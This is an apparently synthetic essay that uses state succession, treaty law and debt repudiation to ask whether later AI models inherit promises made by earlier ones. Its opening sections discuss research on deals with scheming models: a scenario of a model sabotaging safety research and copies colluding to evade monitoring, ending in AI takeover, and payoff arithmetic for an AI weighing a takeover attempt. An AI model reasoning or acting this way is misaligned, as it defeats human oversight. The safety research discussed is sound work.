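# State succession and debt repudiation as analogies for commitments inherited by later AI models

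## What it means for a later AI to inherit a commitment

An inherited commitment is an obligation that one party took on and that others expect its successor to perform. Most known cases come from the history of states. After a revolution or an election, foreign governments and bondholders expect the new rulers to honour treaties they did not sign and repay money they did not spend. Some do, while others declare that the obligations were never theirs. Lawyers have argued for centuries about what binds such rulers, and economists and political scientists have studied why they pay.

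A similar problem could arise with artificial intelligence. AI companies regularly replace a model with a more capable successor, which they may train from the old model or from scratch. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that people make deals with models whose goals they have reason to distrust. Such a model might promise something that falls due only after it has been replaced. Its successor would have taken no part in the deal, might have quite different goals, and might be much harder to hold to any promise. The history of treaties and debts is probably the largest body of evidence on how successors treat inherited promises, but a new AI model differs from a new government in ways that could make this evidence misleading.

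### Why anyone would bargain with a misaligned AI

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model also hides this, and behaves well where it expects people to look. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argue in detail for bargaining with such models. They begin with a story set in 2028, in which an AI company has handed its software engineering to a model called CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q is a schemer, but it knows it is too weak to seize control of the company, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it. The safety team never finds out. Nine months later the company deploys CoCo-R, a misaligned model that can do all of AI research by itself, and an AI takeover follows.

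The three authors think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this. CoCo-Q would mainly provide information and honest work. It would show researchers that it can reason covertly, tell them which security holes it has found, stop sabotaging safety research, and reveal the signals its copies use to collude when the company has one copy monitor another. The company would pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees look after the AI's interests, since an AI is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to check whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal. CoCo-Q could then direct the money to any harmless purpose, such as a cause it favours or computing time to work out its own values.

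In *A very simple model of AI dealmaking*, a deal raises the AI's expected payoff from its best compliant option, which narrows the advantage of its best defiant one. A deal may also work without any calculation of payoffs, because models learn from human writing, and people do not usually cheat a partner who has made them a credible offer.

None of this requires a view on whether an AI has experiences. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the only prerequisite is that AIs act as if they could make deals (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*). Words like "want" and "promise" are shorthand for that behaviour.

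One reason to seek deals with weak models, even though strong ones are the danger, is that a weak model should accept a smaller offer. A model with a good chance of taking over will compare any offer with what a takeover would bring, and it will discount the offer heavily because people might not keep their word. Lukas Finnveden, also of Redwood Research, gives rough numbers in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. Suppose people sincerely offer half of all future resources to an AI for which twice the resources are twice as good. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that they follow through, and the AI halves the value again because it cannot trust the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth an eighth of the future to the AI, which might be just enough to dissuade it from an attempt with a 10% chance of success. By the same arithmetic, a model with a 1% chance would need an offer of only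 about 4%. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris use a similar threshold, calling a model "early" if it has no more than roughly a 1% chance of coming out of a period of very rapid AI progress with significant control of the future.

An early model should expect its developers to replace it soon, so it gains from a later takeover only if a successor takes control and then advances the early model's goals. Redwood Research considers three ways this might happen and is doubtful about all of them.

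- The successor might happen to share the early model's goals. This seems unlikely if training can produce many different goals that all go with good performance, and it is close to impossible if the early model cares about itself in particular.
- The successor might reward the early model for its help. But the two cannot agree on terms in advance, because one of them does not exist yet. The authors compare the early model, in what they call a potentially dubious analogy, to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, and they note that traitors have had mixed results.
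- The early model might steer the successor's training. It would have to do so covertly, and succeed at a task at which its own developers had failed.

Unlike the later AI, people already exist and can negotiate openly, which gives them an advantage as trading partners. Salib (2026) makes a related claim in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems.

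The early model is willing to deal because it doubts that its successors will share its goals. If that doubt is sound, its promises about what those successors will do are not very reliable. A model in CoCo-Q's position is therefore a good source of confessions, but it can offer little assurance that CoCo-R will later do what was promised.

### Deals completed at once and promises that fall due later

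In at least one real trial, reported by Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do instead of deceiving the experimenters. They paired the offer with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. However, offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to bring its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The trial is therefore decent evidence that an offer can change what a model does, but weak evidence that the payment caused the change.

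We can't learn anything about successors from the exchange in which Claude objected and the researchers donated, because neither side owed the other anything afterward. Most of what Redwood Research hopes to buy would likewise leave the AI owing nothing once it has delivered. For example, once CoCo-Q has pointed out a security hole, the company can delete CoCo-Q the next morning and keep everything it bought.

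Two kinds of delay in the Redwood proposal can obscure this. First, the company pays late, so the AI has to trust people, including those who may run the company years later. The proposal treats this as the main obstacle to deals, but it concerns human promises. Second, people may check the AI's work late, because better tools may one day reveal whether CoCo-Q was sabotaging it in 2028. They would be judging what CoCo-Q did or did not do while it was running, and CoCo-R has no part in that. Even a promise by CoCo-Q not to attack the company lapses, in practice, when the company switches it off.

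In deferred performance, the AI's side of the bargain is due after the model that made the bargain is gone, so only a successor can do what was promised. One example is a promise that future AI systems will leave people enough land, energy or income to live on.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a two-period model to give a good reason for wanting such promises. In the first period, people and an AI reach an agreement worth h₁ to the people. The people can then halt the transition to a more capable and more independent AI, which preserves h₁, or let it go ahead and bargain again from a weaker position. They will halt whenever they expect the later bargain to give them less than h₁. Sometimes this is wasteful, because some division of the later, larger gains would have left both sides better off than halting. The waste would disappear if the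 AI could bind itself in the first period to giving people a set share of the gains in the second. If it can't, the two sides face a commitment problem, in which a bargain they both want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Mohseni concludes that people should build devices for committing AI to future terms while they can still halt the transition.

In the two-period model, though, the AI is the same party throughout, and only its power changes. It cares about people equally in both periods. When a company replaces one AI model with another, both power and values may change, so the difficulty is worse than in the two-period model.

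### Models A and B

The report uses one example from here on. Model A accepts a payment from people now and promises in return that it and its successors will leave people a resource worth 100 units. The company then replaces Model A with the more capable Model B. The resource is still there, and Model B could use it for its own purposes.

If the people who paid for the promise thought Model B would keep it with probability q, it was worth 100q units on the day they paid. At q = 0.3, they should have paid no more than 30 units. The promise's value depended almost entirely on q, and even if Model A was sincere, that had little effect on q.

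The payment also gives Model B little incentive to comply, because it went to Model A and people cannot take it back. If people had held back part of the payment and offered it to Model B on delivery, they would have leverage, meaning something the party owed can give or withhold after the successor has taken over.

### The vocabulary of states

International law distinguishes a change of government from a state succession, although both look like a new party taking over. In a change of government, new rulers take power by election, coup or revolution, but the state legally remains the same. Iran, for example, remained the same state when revolutionaries replaced the Shah's government in 1979. In a state succession, one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia at the start of 1993. The 1983 United Nations convention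 on state property, archives and debts uses "succession of States" only in the second sense.

A new state often takes over its predecessor's acts as well as its land, so the line between the two is less clear in practice than in theory. For example, the Dutch government's list of parties to the *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties* (1978) says the Czech Republic signed on 30 August 1979. Czechoslovakia signed on that day, more than thirteen years before the Czech Republic existed.

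A successor can fail to keep an inherited commitment by repudiating it or by defaulting on it. A debtor repudiates when it declares that the obligation does not bind it, as the Bolshevik government did in 1918 when it annulled the loans that the tsars had raised abroad. A debtor defaults when it fails to pay a debt it still admits, as Argentina did when it stopped payments to its bondholders at the end of 2001. Model B would repudiate if it held that Model A's promise did not bind it, and would default if it accepted the promise but used up the resource anyway. People are 100 units short in both cases, but only a default leaves them with an acknowledged claim, which they may be able to settle later for 40 or 50 units.

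### Four views of what a successor owes or does

Four views of successor regimes recur in law and political economy. All four concern states, so applying them to Model B is an inference.

- Continuity: the obligation belongs to the state and not to the rulers who happened to sign, so it passes to whoever governs next.
- The clean slate: a new state owes only what it accepts for itself.
- Odious debt: a successor may refuse a debt that its predecessor took on without the people's consent and against their interest, from a lender who knew this.
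- Self-interest: successors pay when paying serves them and stop when it does not, whatever they owe.

Continuity, the clean slate and odious debt are rules about what a successor ought to pay, while self-interest is a prediction about what it will pay. The prediction is therefore compatible with any of the rules. A government may refuse to pay a debt it owes, or pay one it doesn't owe because it hopes to borrow again. Counting which governments paid thus tests the prediction fairly directly but gives only indirect evidence about the rules.

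### The two questions on which the step to AI turns

A later model has more reason to keep an inherited commitment if it still needs something from the people it owes. A new government nearly always needs loans, trade and recognition by other states. Model B might need people too, if they still run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Mohseni counts this dependence as one of two sources of human leverage over an AI, along with the harm people can do to it if bargaining breaks down. Both could shrink as AI systems grow more capable, and *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word.

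There is usually an accepted answer to whether a later state is the same party as an earlier one, though lawyers dispute the hard cases. There is no settled practice for deciding this about AI models. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, observes that the question becomes unavoidable once developers fine-tune a system (train it further), distil it (train another system to imitate it) or copy it. Even if a descendant keeps much of the original's inner workings, someone still has to decide whether it counts as the party that made the arrangement.

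*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines rules that AI agents drafted over 40 sessions. The agents wrote rules on consent to modification in 35 of those sessions, but no clause addresses whether consent given before a rollback to an earlier version, a fork into several versions or a rewrite still binds the entity that exists afterwards.

The problem may start even before a model is replaced. Transformer questions whether a deal with one running copy of a model binds the other copies, let alone the next model. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about its deal, which might spread knowledge of the terms across copies, but knowing the terms would not be enough to bind them.

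How much each question matters depends on which view of successors is right. If self-interest explains the record, Model B's identity hardly matters, because even a model with no connection to the bargain would leave the 100 units alone if it needed next year's chips. If continuity is the right rule, whether Model B owes anything depends on its identity, and people could have a valid claim against a model but no way to enforce it.

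## The view that obligations outlive the government that made them

A company that replaces its directors still owes its bank, because the company borrowed the money and the directors only signed for it. The continuity view treats the state like the company and the government like its directors. On this view, the state is a legal person with a territory and a population, and it can last for centuries.

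Without such a rule, a state could shed its debts by rewriting its constitution. Lenders could count on repayment only while the government that borrowed from them lasted, and few governments last as long as a thirty-year bond. The rule also benefits new governments, because they inherit rights as well as obligations. They can collect what others owed the old government and hold foreign states to the treaties it signed.

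### The French treaties in 1793

In 1778 the United States signed a treaty of commerce and a treaty of alliance with Louis XVI's France. In the treaty of alliance, it guaranteed France's islands in the West Indies. By April 1793 the French had abolished the monarchy, beheaded the king and gone to war with Britain and other powers. A minister from the new republic was on his way to see George Washington, who asked his cabinet whether the treaties still held.

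Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, argued in his *Opinion on the Treaties with France* of 28 April 1793 that the treaties outlived the French monarchy. He regarded the people of a nation as the source of all authority in it and rulers as their agents, whom they may change whenever they like, so acts that these agents perform with the nation's authority are the nation's own acts. He therefore held that the treaties were agreements "between the two nations of America and France", both of which still existed, rather than agreements with "Louis Capet", as the revolutionaries called the king.

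Jefferson thought nations must keep their agreements for the same moral reason that individuals must, since people do not lose their duties by forming a nation. Nations are also excused, as individuals are, from doing the impossible and from keeping a promise that would destroy them. But the danger must be great, inevitable and imminent, and he did not think uncertainty about how the French Revolution would end met that standard. "If possibilities would avoid contracts, there never could be a valid contract," he wrote. Even when the danger is real, a state may drop only the dangerous clause, and it may owe compensation.

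Jefferson also checked his view against four standard writers on the law of nations. Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and Christian Wolff all held that a treaty with a free people survives a change in that people's form of government. In Grotius's image, the body stays the same though the head changes. They made an exception for treaties meant to preserve a form of government, such as a league of free cities to defend their freedom. Emer de Vattel let an ally renounce a treaty if the change made it useless, dangerous or disagreeable, which Jefferson dismissed as a stray remark that contradicted the rest of Vattel's book. The other three support Jefferson a little less than he suggests, because the passages he quotes concern treaties with free peoples, and he himself called the France of 1778 "a perfect despotism".

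Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, wanted to suspend the treaties and decide later whether to renounce them. In the text that Teaching American History publishes as *Cabinet Paper to the President*, he accepts that a nation may change its government as it pleases but argues that it may not impose the consequences on its allies, because that would give it power over their happiness as well as its own. In his view, the United States could leave the treaties if the changes in France made them useless, dangerous or hurtful to it.

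Washington had also asked whether the guarantee applied at all to a partly offensive war (*Questions Stated by the President regarding matters of France*, Papers of the War Department). In a paper of 2 May, also published by Teaching American History, Hamilton made a second argument, that France had declared war first on every one of its enemies. If the guarantee covered only defensive wars, the United States could stay out while admitting that the treaties still bound it.

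Hamilton and Jefferson were arguing about whether the other party may leave an agreement when a regime changes, not whether the successor may. By extension, people who still owed Model A part of its payment might want to be released if its successor, Model B, proved far more dangerous. Hamilton's reasoning would support releasing them, while Jefferson's would require them to show that the danger was close and severe.

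Washington received the French minister without the reservations Hamilton wanted. Congress did not annul the treaties until 1798, on the ground that France had violated them. Countries end a treaty this way when it is still in force, so the annulment fits Jefferson's view better than Hamilton's.

### Article VI of the United States Constitution

Jefferson pointed out that both nations had changed their form of government since signing. The United States had replaced the Articles of Confederation with the Constitution, which took effect in 1789. Article VI of the Constitution makes debts and engagements from before its adoption as valid against the United States as they were under the Confederation.

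Article VI of the US Constitution adopted the Confederation's obligations, so creditors did not have to rely on a disputed principle. However, it made the old debts only as valid as they had been under the Confederation, when they were not worth much because Congress could not levy taxes and had fallen behind on its payments. The new government's power to tax helped creditors at least as much as the clause did.

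For AI, the closest equivalent would be to build Model A's commitments into Model B from the start, for example through training. The usefulness of this approach would depend on whether the training worked, which is a separate question from whether the promise was binding.

### The Tinoco arbitration

The best-known ruling on continuity concerns a restored government in Costa Rica that tried to cancel almost everything its predecessor had done. The full decision is in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

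In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González, whom he accused of seeking re-election in violation of the constitution. Tinoco held an election and won about 61,000 votes to his opponent's 259. In June a new constitution replaced the one from 1871. Tinoco governed for two years without serious resistance, and twenty states recognised his government. The United States refused to recognise it because he had taken power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy followed its lead.

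By the spring of 1919 Tinoco had lost his popularity and was short of money. He left for Europe in August, and his government fell in September. A provisional government stopped the courts from hearing claims against the state, and the country then restored the old constitution and held elections. In August 1920 the new Congress passed the Law of Nullities over the president's veto. The law repudiated the Tinoco government's obligations by annulling every contract the executive had made with private persons while he was in power, along with his last issues of currency.

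The cancellations hurt two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in cancelled banknotes, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held a cancelled oil concession. Britain took up their claims, and in January 1922 Britain and Costa Rica agreed to submit the dispute to a single arbitrator, William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States and a former president.

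### Taft's ruling on continuity

Costa Rica made four general objections, and Taft rejected all of them.

- Tinoco's had not been a real government. Taft replied that the test is control: whether everyone within the government's reach accepts its authority, and whether any rival claims to govern in its place. Tinoco passed easily. Refusal by foreign states to recognise a government is normally evidence that it lacks control, but the refusals here rested on how Tinoco had come to power, so they proved little about whether he had it.
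- Tinoco had violated the constitution of 1871. Taft thought it a contradiction in terms to demand that a revolution obey the constitution it overthrows. If this were the test, no revolution could ever produce a government.
- Britain had refused to recognise Tinoco and could not now rely on his acts. Taft answered that a party loses the right to change its position only if someone else has relied on it and would suffer from the change. The restored government had not acted in reliance on Britain's refusal.
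- The companies should have gone to Costa Rica's own courts. But the provisional government had closed the courts to such claims, and the Congress that passed the Law of Nullities had since elected new judges. Those judges would also have had to apply the restored constitution, which for this purpose was like a law passed after the event.

Taft relied on the jurist John Bassett Moore for the general principle. Moore had written that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". Taft also quoted Edwin Borchard, who held that the loans and contracts of a government in full control bind the state, even if that government took power unlawfully. On this reasoning, Tinoco's government was part of the continuous government of Costa Rica, and its successor could not cancel its obligations to foreigners by passing a law.

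Taft still had to decide whether there were any valid obligations to inherit. He set aside the Law of Nullities and the constitution of 1871, asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government, and found that neither would have been.

### Why the bank lost

In July 1919, with Tinoco's government close to collapse, his treasury minister deposited a cheque for one million colones at the Royal Bank. The bank cashed it at the state-supervised Banco Internacional for a thousand notes of 1,000 colones each. These were unissued bonds that the government was using as money, and the Royal Bank agreed to keep them out of circulation until proper notes replaced them. It later passed on two of them, which left the other 998 in dispute.

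Britain said the government had drawn on the deposit for public purposes, and produced an account listing items such as debt service and the police. Costa Rica produced a further account from the treasury's books, which showed that the government had received a credit of $200,000 at the same bank the day after the deposit, and that two cheques for $100,000 each had used up that credit on 2 August. One cheque paid for Federico Tinoco's "approaching trip abroad", and the other paid his brother José Joaquín four years' salary and office expenses in advance as minister to Italy. The amounts and dates matched closely, the bank offered no explanation, and Taft concluded that the deposit had funded both payments.

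A bank can ordinarily assume that a government's cheques are for government business. But an agent of the Royal Bank testified that people already knew for certain that the Tinocos were about to leave. Taft therefore held that the bank had to prove "actual furnishing of money to the government for its legitimate use", which it could not do because the money had financed the two Tinocos' exile.

The bank still received something. José Joaquín was killed on 10 August 1919 during a protest against the government in the capital. Costa Rica later sued his estate for the $100,000 he had received, and his widow settled by mortgaging two properties for the full amount. Taft decided that Costa Rica could not deny that it owed the bank this money and also keep the mortgage that secured its return. He ordered it to give the bank the mortgage in exchange for the 998 notes.

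### Why the oil company lost

The oil company's contract, signed in June 1918, gave it the right to explore four of the country's eight provinces for twelve years and to exploit whatever it found for fifty. The company would pay a royalty of 25 cents a ton and be exempt from most future taxes. It had performed in good faith, spending at least 200,000 colones on exploration and 300,000 on importing machinery and other preparations.

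However, under Tinoco's constitution of 1917, only the two chambers of Congress sitting together could approve changes in taxation, and only the Chamber of Deputies had approved this contract. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company for the same reason. Taft found the tax clause too important to the contract to be removed, so the whole concession was invalid and Tinoco's government could have refused to honour it.

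Taft established that a successor inherits its predecessor's legal position as it stood, including the defences, so the two results are consistent with continuity even though they can look like a defeat for it. Campaigners against the debts of dictators often cite the case. Ludington, Gulati and Brophy (2010), in *Applied Legal History*, accept that it supports two parts of the usual definition of odious debt, the lack of benefit to the people and the lender's knowledge, but deny that it supports the requirement that the borrower be a despot. Taft's reasoning supports their reading, since he would have upheld an honest loan to Tinoco. His ruling that Tinoco's acts bound the state did not in the end require Costa Rica to pay any debt out of public funds, so the case is better evidence of what a tribunal would hold than of what a government would do.

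Due-Gundersen (2014), in *The Cracks of Peaceful Regime Change*, explains the outcome politically. On this account, Taft, who favoured using American finance to gain influence abroad, granted the bank partial repayment so that banks would keep lending to Latin America. The terms of the award make this hard to accept, because the bank got a claim on a dead man's estate, and any banker who read the decision would have learned to examine such loans more carefully.

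Under Taft's approach, even if Model B fully accepted continuity, it could still raise any defence that had been open to Model A, such as that nobody had authorised Model A to give away 100 units or to speak for later models. The oil company spent its money on a promise from a body that lacked the power to make it, and people who pay Model A could easily do the same. Before paying, they would need to settle whether Model A has the authority to make the promise, presumably with the company that develops both models.

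### What the rule rests on

The idea of a legal person only identifies the debtor and doesn't explain why Costa Ricans in 1923 should have had to pay for what Tinoco did in 1918, though lawyers often state the rule as if it followed from that idea. Facts about states that are usually true together support the rule better.

One argument for this view is that the population remains when the government changes. Most Costa Ricans who lived under Tinoco also lived under González and under the restored government, and if a loan paid for a road, they still had the road. The argument is weaker when the money never reached them, which is why the Royal Bank of Canada's case was so poor. Critics of odious debt also start from such cases.

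Assets pass along with debts. Pufendorf thought that when the people replace a republic with a king, he takes on their earlier engagements along with the crown. The same principle applies in inheritance, where an heir who takes a house takes it subject to the mortgage. Taft applied a similar principle when he refused to let Costa Rica both reject the bank's claim and keep the widow's mortgage.

Outsiders also need a government they can safely make agreements with. In a passage Jefferson quotes, Vattel calls the keeping of promises our security for "things which can not be delivered or executed on the spot". A foreign company in 1918 could deal with Tinoco or not deal with Costa Rica at all. If his acts had not bound later governments, a careful company would have stayed away, and it would have been wary of his successors too, since they might also fall. Jefferson's and Taft's positions both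 let outsiders sign agreements without first judging whether a government is legitimate.

Inferring from the cases of states, these supports carry over to AI unevenly. Outsiders' need for lasting promises carries over best, since nobody will give much in return for a promise that lapses when the next model is released. Assets carry over in part, because Model B could access the 100 units and perhaps much of what Model A had learned. The lasting legal person is most plausibly the developer, which keeps its property and can still be sued after it replaces a model. But the developer could honour a promise about Model B's conduct only while it controlled Model B, and people would need the promise most if the developer had lost that control. AI has no obvious counterpart to a population that lives on under successive governments.

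### Owing and paying

The continuity rule holds successor governments to their predecessors' obligations, but their record of paying is mixed. Moore's examples of governments that paid include that of Louis XVIII, which compensated foreigners as far as it could for losses Napoleon had caused. But foreign armies had put Louis on the throne, and he had reasons to satisfy their governments whatever the law required. Borchard admitted that some Latin American states declared the acts of usurpers void once the old government returned.

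It is hard to tell from the record alone whether governments pay inherited debts because a rule requires it. Ludington and colleagues call the succession of governments to debts a "generally strict rule", but they note that no treaty covers it. The 1978 Vienna Convention deals with the succession of states, not governments. A court would therefore have to rely on customary law, which requires that states repeatedly act in a certain way out of a sense of obligation. A government that pays because it fears its lenders is evidence of the practice but not of the sense of obligation.

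*Can The "Odious Debt" Incurred By Leaders Like Saddam Be Forgiven?* (Raghunath, 2003) reports that South Africa's democratic government was spending 20% of its budget on loans that had propped up the apartheid regime. The government had forgiven Namibia's comparable debts, so it evidently saw some merit in the argument against paying. But it paid its own debts because repudiation would have wrecked its credit rating.

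In Costa Rica, too, the rule had no effect until someone with power invoked it. Congress repudiated the contracts despite the rule, and the dispute reached Taft because Britain pressed it. Under the arbitration agreement (official British text, FCDO 1923), both governments pledged their national honour to comply with his decision. An American lender would have had no such help, because in February 1917 the United States had warned its citizens that it would not support claims arising from dealings with Tinoco. Under Taft's test, an honest American loan would have bound Costa Rica as firmly as an honest British one, but the American lender would have had to depend on what Taft called the new government's "sense of justice".

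## The view that a new state starts free of old obligations

The continuity rule treats a government as the agent of a lasting people, so it works badly where the people never accepted the government as their agent. Colonial rule is the clearest example. When Britain or France signed a treaty covering a colony, most of the colony's inhabitants had no say in choosing that government and no lawful way to remove it. On the clean-slate view, the state they form at independence owes nothing under the treaty unless it accepts it.

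The case for this view uses the same principle of agency that Thomas Jefferson used to defend the French treaties in 1793, which is that an agent can bind only those who gave him authority. If a man sells his neighbour's horse without asking, the neighbour keeps the horse, and even a buyer who paid in good faith has to get his money back from the seller. Likewise, a colonial power's promises bind only the colonial power. It usually still exists after the colony leaves, so the other party can hold it to what it signed. The view is harder to defend when the old state has disappeared, because the other party then has no one to claim against.

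The argument from consent looks strong when applied to AI, because Model B did not exist when Model A promised to leave people 100 units, and so had even less say than a colony's inhabitants. But the argument about remedies looks weak. Model A is gone, so if its promise does not bind Model B, people can turn only to the company that developed both.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written from France on 6 September 1789, Jefferson denied that any generation may bind the next, even in a country that governs itself. He started from a principle he considered self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use the earth and enjoy what it yields but do not own it. Jefferson believed nobody had yet asked whether one generation can bind another, but the historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in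 Usufruct to the Living*, considers much of the letter commonplace for its time.

Jefferson began with a single landholder. He argued that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies, and the land returns to society, whose laws may give it to his children or his creditor. If an heir has to pay the dead man's debts, it is because of those laws and not because of natural right. If a man had a natural right to burden his land with debt, he could spend in one lifetime what it would yield over several, and the land would belong to the dead. A nation has no more rights than its members put together, so it has no natural right to burden later generations with its debts either. Society's laws can make an heir pay, but no such law applies between generations. In Jefferson's words, "one generation is to another as one independant nation to another".

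To find out how long a debt could last, Jefferson imagined a generation born on the same day, who all turn 21 together and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. In a real population people die and come of age every day, so he let a debt run until half of the adults alive when the nation contracted it had died. He took the death rates from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which recorded the ages at which 23,994 people died. A society with 23,994 births a year and those death rates would always have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years.

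The choice of half makes sense because, in this society, one person comes of age for each adult who dies. After about 19 years, the people who could have agreed to the debt are therefore no longer a majority.

Jefferson gave an example of what he wanted to prevent. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa, paid no interest for 19 years, and promised 12⅝% a year for ever after. The borrowers would spend the money on food and drink, pay nothing, and leave the debt to their successors. The lenders would lose nothing by waiting, because the rate is almost exactly what a lender who wanted 5% would charge. A debt growing at 5% a year multiplies by about 2.53 in 19 years, and 5% of that is about 12.6% of the original loan. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe none of it.

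He wanted France to write the limit into its new constitution so that lenders would know the rule in advance and governments would find it harder to borrow for wars. He thought France could easily pay the interest on its existing debt, and he treated paying it as a matter of honour or expediency. He also thought that constitutions and laws should expire after 19 years. He did not consider the power to repeal old laws an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a living majority from getting its way.

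The letter can be reconciled with his defence of the French treaties. By 1793 France had changed its rulers, while the letter concerns a change in the people themselves. The treaties also dated from 1778, so by his calculation they had four years left.

Jefferson's assumption that a whole generation dies on a single day is a simplification for nations but fairly realistic for AI, since a company can replace one model with another overnight. If his rule applied, a model that expected to run for nine months could make promises covering those months, but any promise due after its replacement would be void. However, his rule depends on the living having a natural right to the earth. It is not obvious that Model B has any such right to the 100 units, and the people who paid for them are also among the living.

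### Madison's reply

James Madison, then a member of the first Congress, answered Jefferson on 4 February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he called the idea a great one but doubted that it was compatible with "the course of human affairs". His main objection was that even if nature gives the living the land, the dead cleared it, built on it and defended it. These improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them".

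A debt can be fair to people who never agreed to it. Madison gave the example of a debt taken on to repel a conquest whose evils would have lasted for generations. He thought the United States' own debt might be of this kind, and that 19 years might be too short to repay it. Under his test, the debts the dead leave to the living must not exceed the benefits they leave. This test helps creditors less than it first appears to, because he admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass it.

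Madison also attacked the idea that obligations need the express agreement of those they bind. Jefferson let a majority bind everyone, but Madison replied that majorities don't have this power by nature. People must first have agreed to majority rule, and those born later have agreed to it only tacitly, by not objecting. If tacit agreement counts, it can also bind the living to an old debt. If it doesn't, anyone who comes of age could refuse to obey any law, including one passed the day before. This is a good objection to Jefferson's 19-year cut-off, under which a person who turned 21 the day after the nation took out a loan would have to help repay it for the full term without having been asked.

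His remaining objections were practical. If all laws lapsed at a fixed date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to renew the old rules. A constitution that expired regularly would never gain the respect that comes with age, and the country might have no government between one constitution and the next.

I think Madison has the stronger argument about debts, but under his test, creditors have a claim only for what the successor received.

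Suppose Model A had spent people's payment on something that Model B later used and that was worth 60 units to Model B. Madison's reasoning would support a claim on Model B for up to 60 of the promised 100 units. If Model A had spent the payment on itself, people would have no claim on Model B.

### The 1978 Convention on treaties

By the 1970s dozens of former colonies had become independent, and the United Nations wanted written rules for their treaties. The International Law Commission, its body of legal experts, drafted the *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, which a conference adopted in August 1978.

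The Convention gives former colonies, which it calls newly independent states, a clean slate. Under Article 16, such a state need not keep a treaty in force merely because the treaty applied to its territory before independence. But it may join most treaties with many parties by sending a notification of succession, a written statement that it consents to be bound. The state counts as a party from the day of independence, or from the day the treaty took effect if that was later. The treaty is normally suspended until the notification arrives, however. The other parties can object only in limited cases, for example if the new state's membership would defeat the treaty's purpose.

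A treaty between two states continues only if the new state and the other party both agree, expressly or through their conduct. Under Article 8, an agreement that passes a colonial power's treaties on to the colony does not by itself create obligations towards other countries.

Other new states get almost the opposite rule. When part of a state breaks away, or a whole state breaks up, Article 34 keeps the old treaties in force for each new state. Article 35 does the same for whatever remains of the old state. Neither article applies if the states concerned agree otherwise, or if keeping a treaty in force would defeat its purpose or radically change the conditions for its operation.

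Boundaries stay in place under every kind of succession. Article 11 protects a boundary set by treaty and the rights and duties that go with it. A new state can hardly inherit more land than its predecessor held, and neighbours would have reason to fear every declaration of independence if it reopened their borders. Article 12 also preserves certain rights over the use of territory, such as a restriction that benefits a neighbouring country, but not agreements to host foreign military bases.

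Following Article 12, people could draft a promise like Model A's so that the restriction attached to the 100 units themselves, and whoever controlled the resource took it subject to their claim. Under Article 10, however, a treaty provision that a successor state shall be a party takes effect only when the successor accepts it in writing. By analogy, Model A's statement that its successors will comply would be only an invitation to Model B.

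The Convention entered into force on 6 November 1996, after most colonies had become independent. The United Nations' *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de traités*, the official record of its membership, lists 23 parties. The latest to join was Brazil, in 2019. Six of the 23 are former Yugoslav republics that took over Yugoslavia's ratification.

A new state is not a party to any treaty on its first day, so a treaty about inheriting treaties does not bind it until it consents, however many other states have joined. The Convention also covers only successions that happen after it enters into force, unless the states involved declare otherwise, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia did. Rules that people and Model A agreed on for all later models would have the same problem, because Model B would have to accept the rules before they could determine what it had inherited.

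### Whether every new state should have a clean slate

Dumberry (2015), in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties*, argues that the Convention's two rules are inconsistent for treaties between two states. The Commission gave former colonies a clean slate on treaties with many parties to protect their right to self-determination, since colonial rule had denied them any say. It did the same for treaties between two states for a different reason, which was that each side had chosen its partner. A country that signed a trade agreement with a large empire might not want the same terms with a small island that had just left it.

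Dumberry argues that if this second reason, the need for the other country's consent, holds when an empire loses a colony, it must also hold when a federation breaks up. He finds that the Commission originally applied the point to all new states, then moved it into the part of the draft on former colonies without explaining why. He would therefore let a treaty between two states continue only if both agree, whatever the kind of succession.

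The drafting history supports him. In 1972 the Commission proposed a clean slate for states that secede, partly because it seemed unfair to hold them to treaties they had no part in making. In 1974 it proposed instead that the treaties continue to bind them, except where the secession resembled decolonisation. Several developing countries feared that this exception would encourage separatists, and the 1978 conference removed it. Governments' worries about their own territory thus considerably influenced the final rule on secession.

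In 2013, a tribunal took a more moderate position in a dispute over whether an investment treaty between China and Laos covered Macao. The tribunal thought it excessive to treat every treaty between two states as too personal to survive a succession, and preferred to decide case by case.

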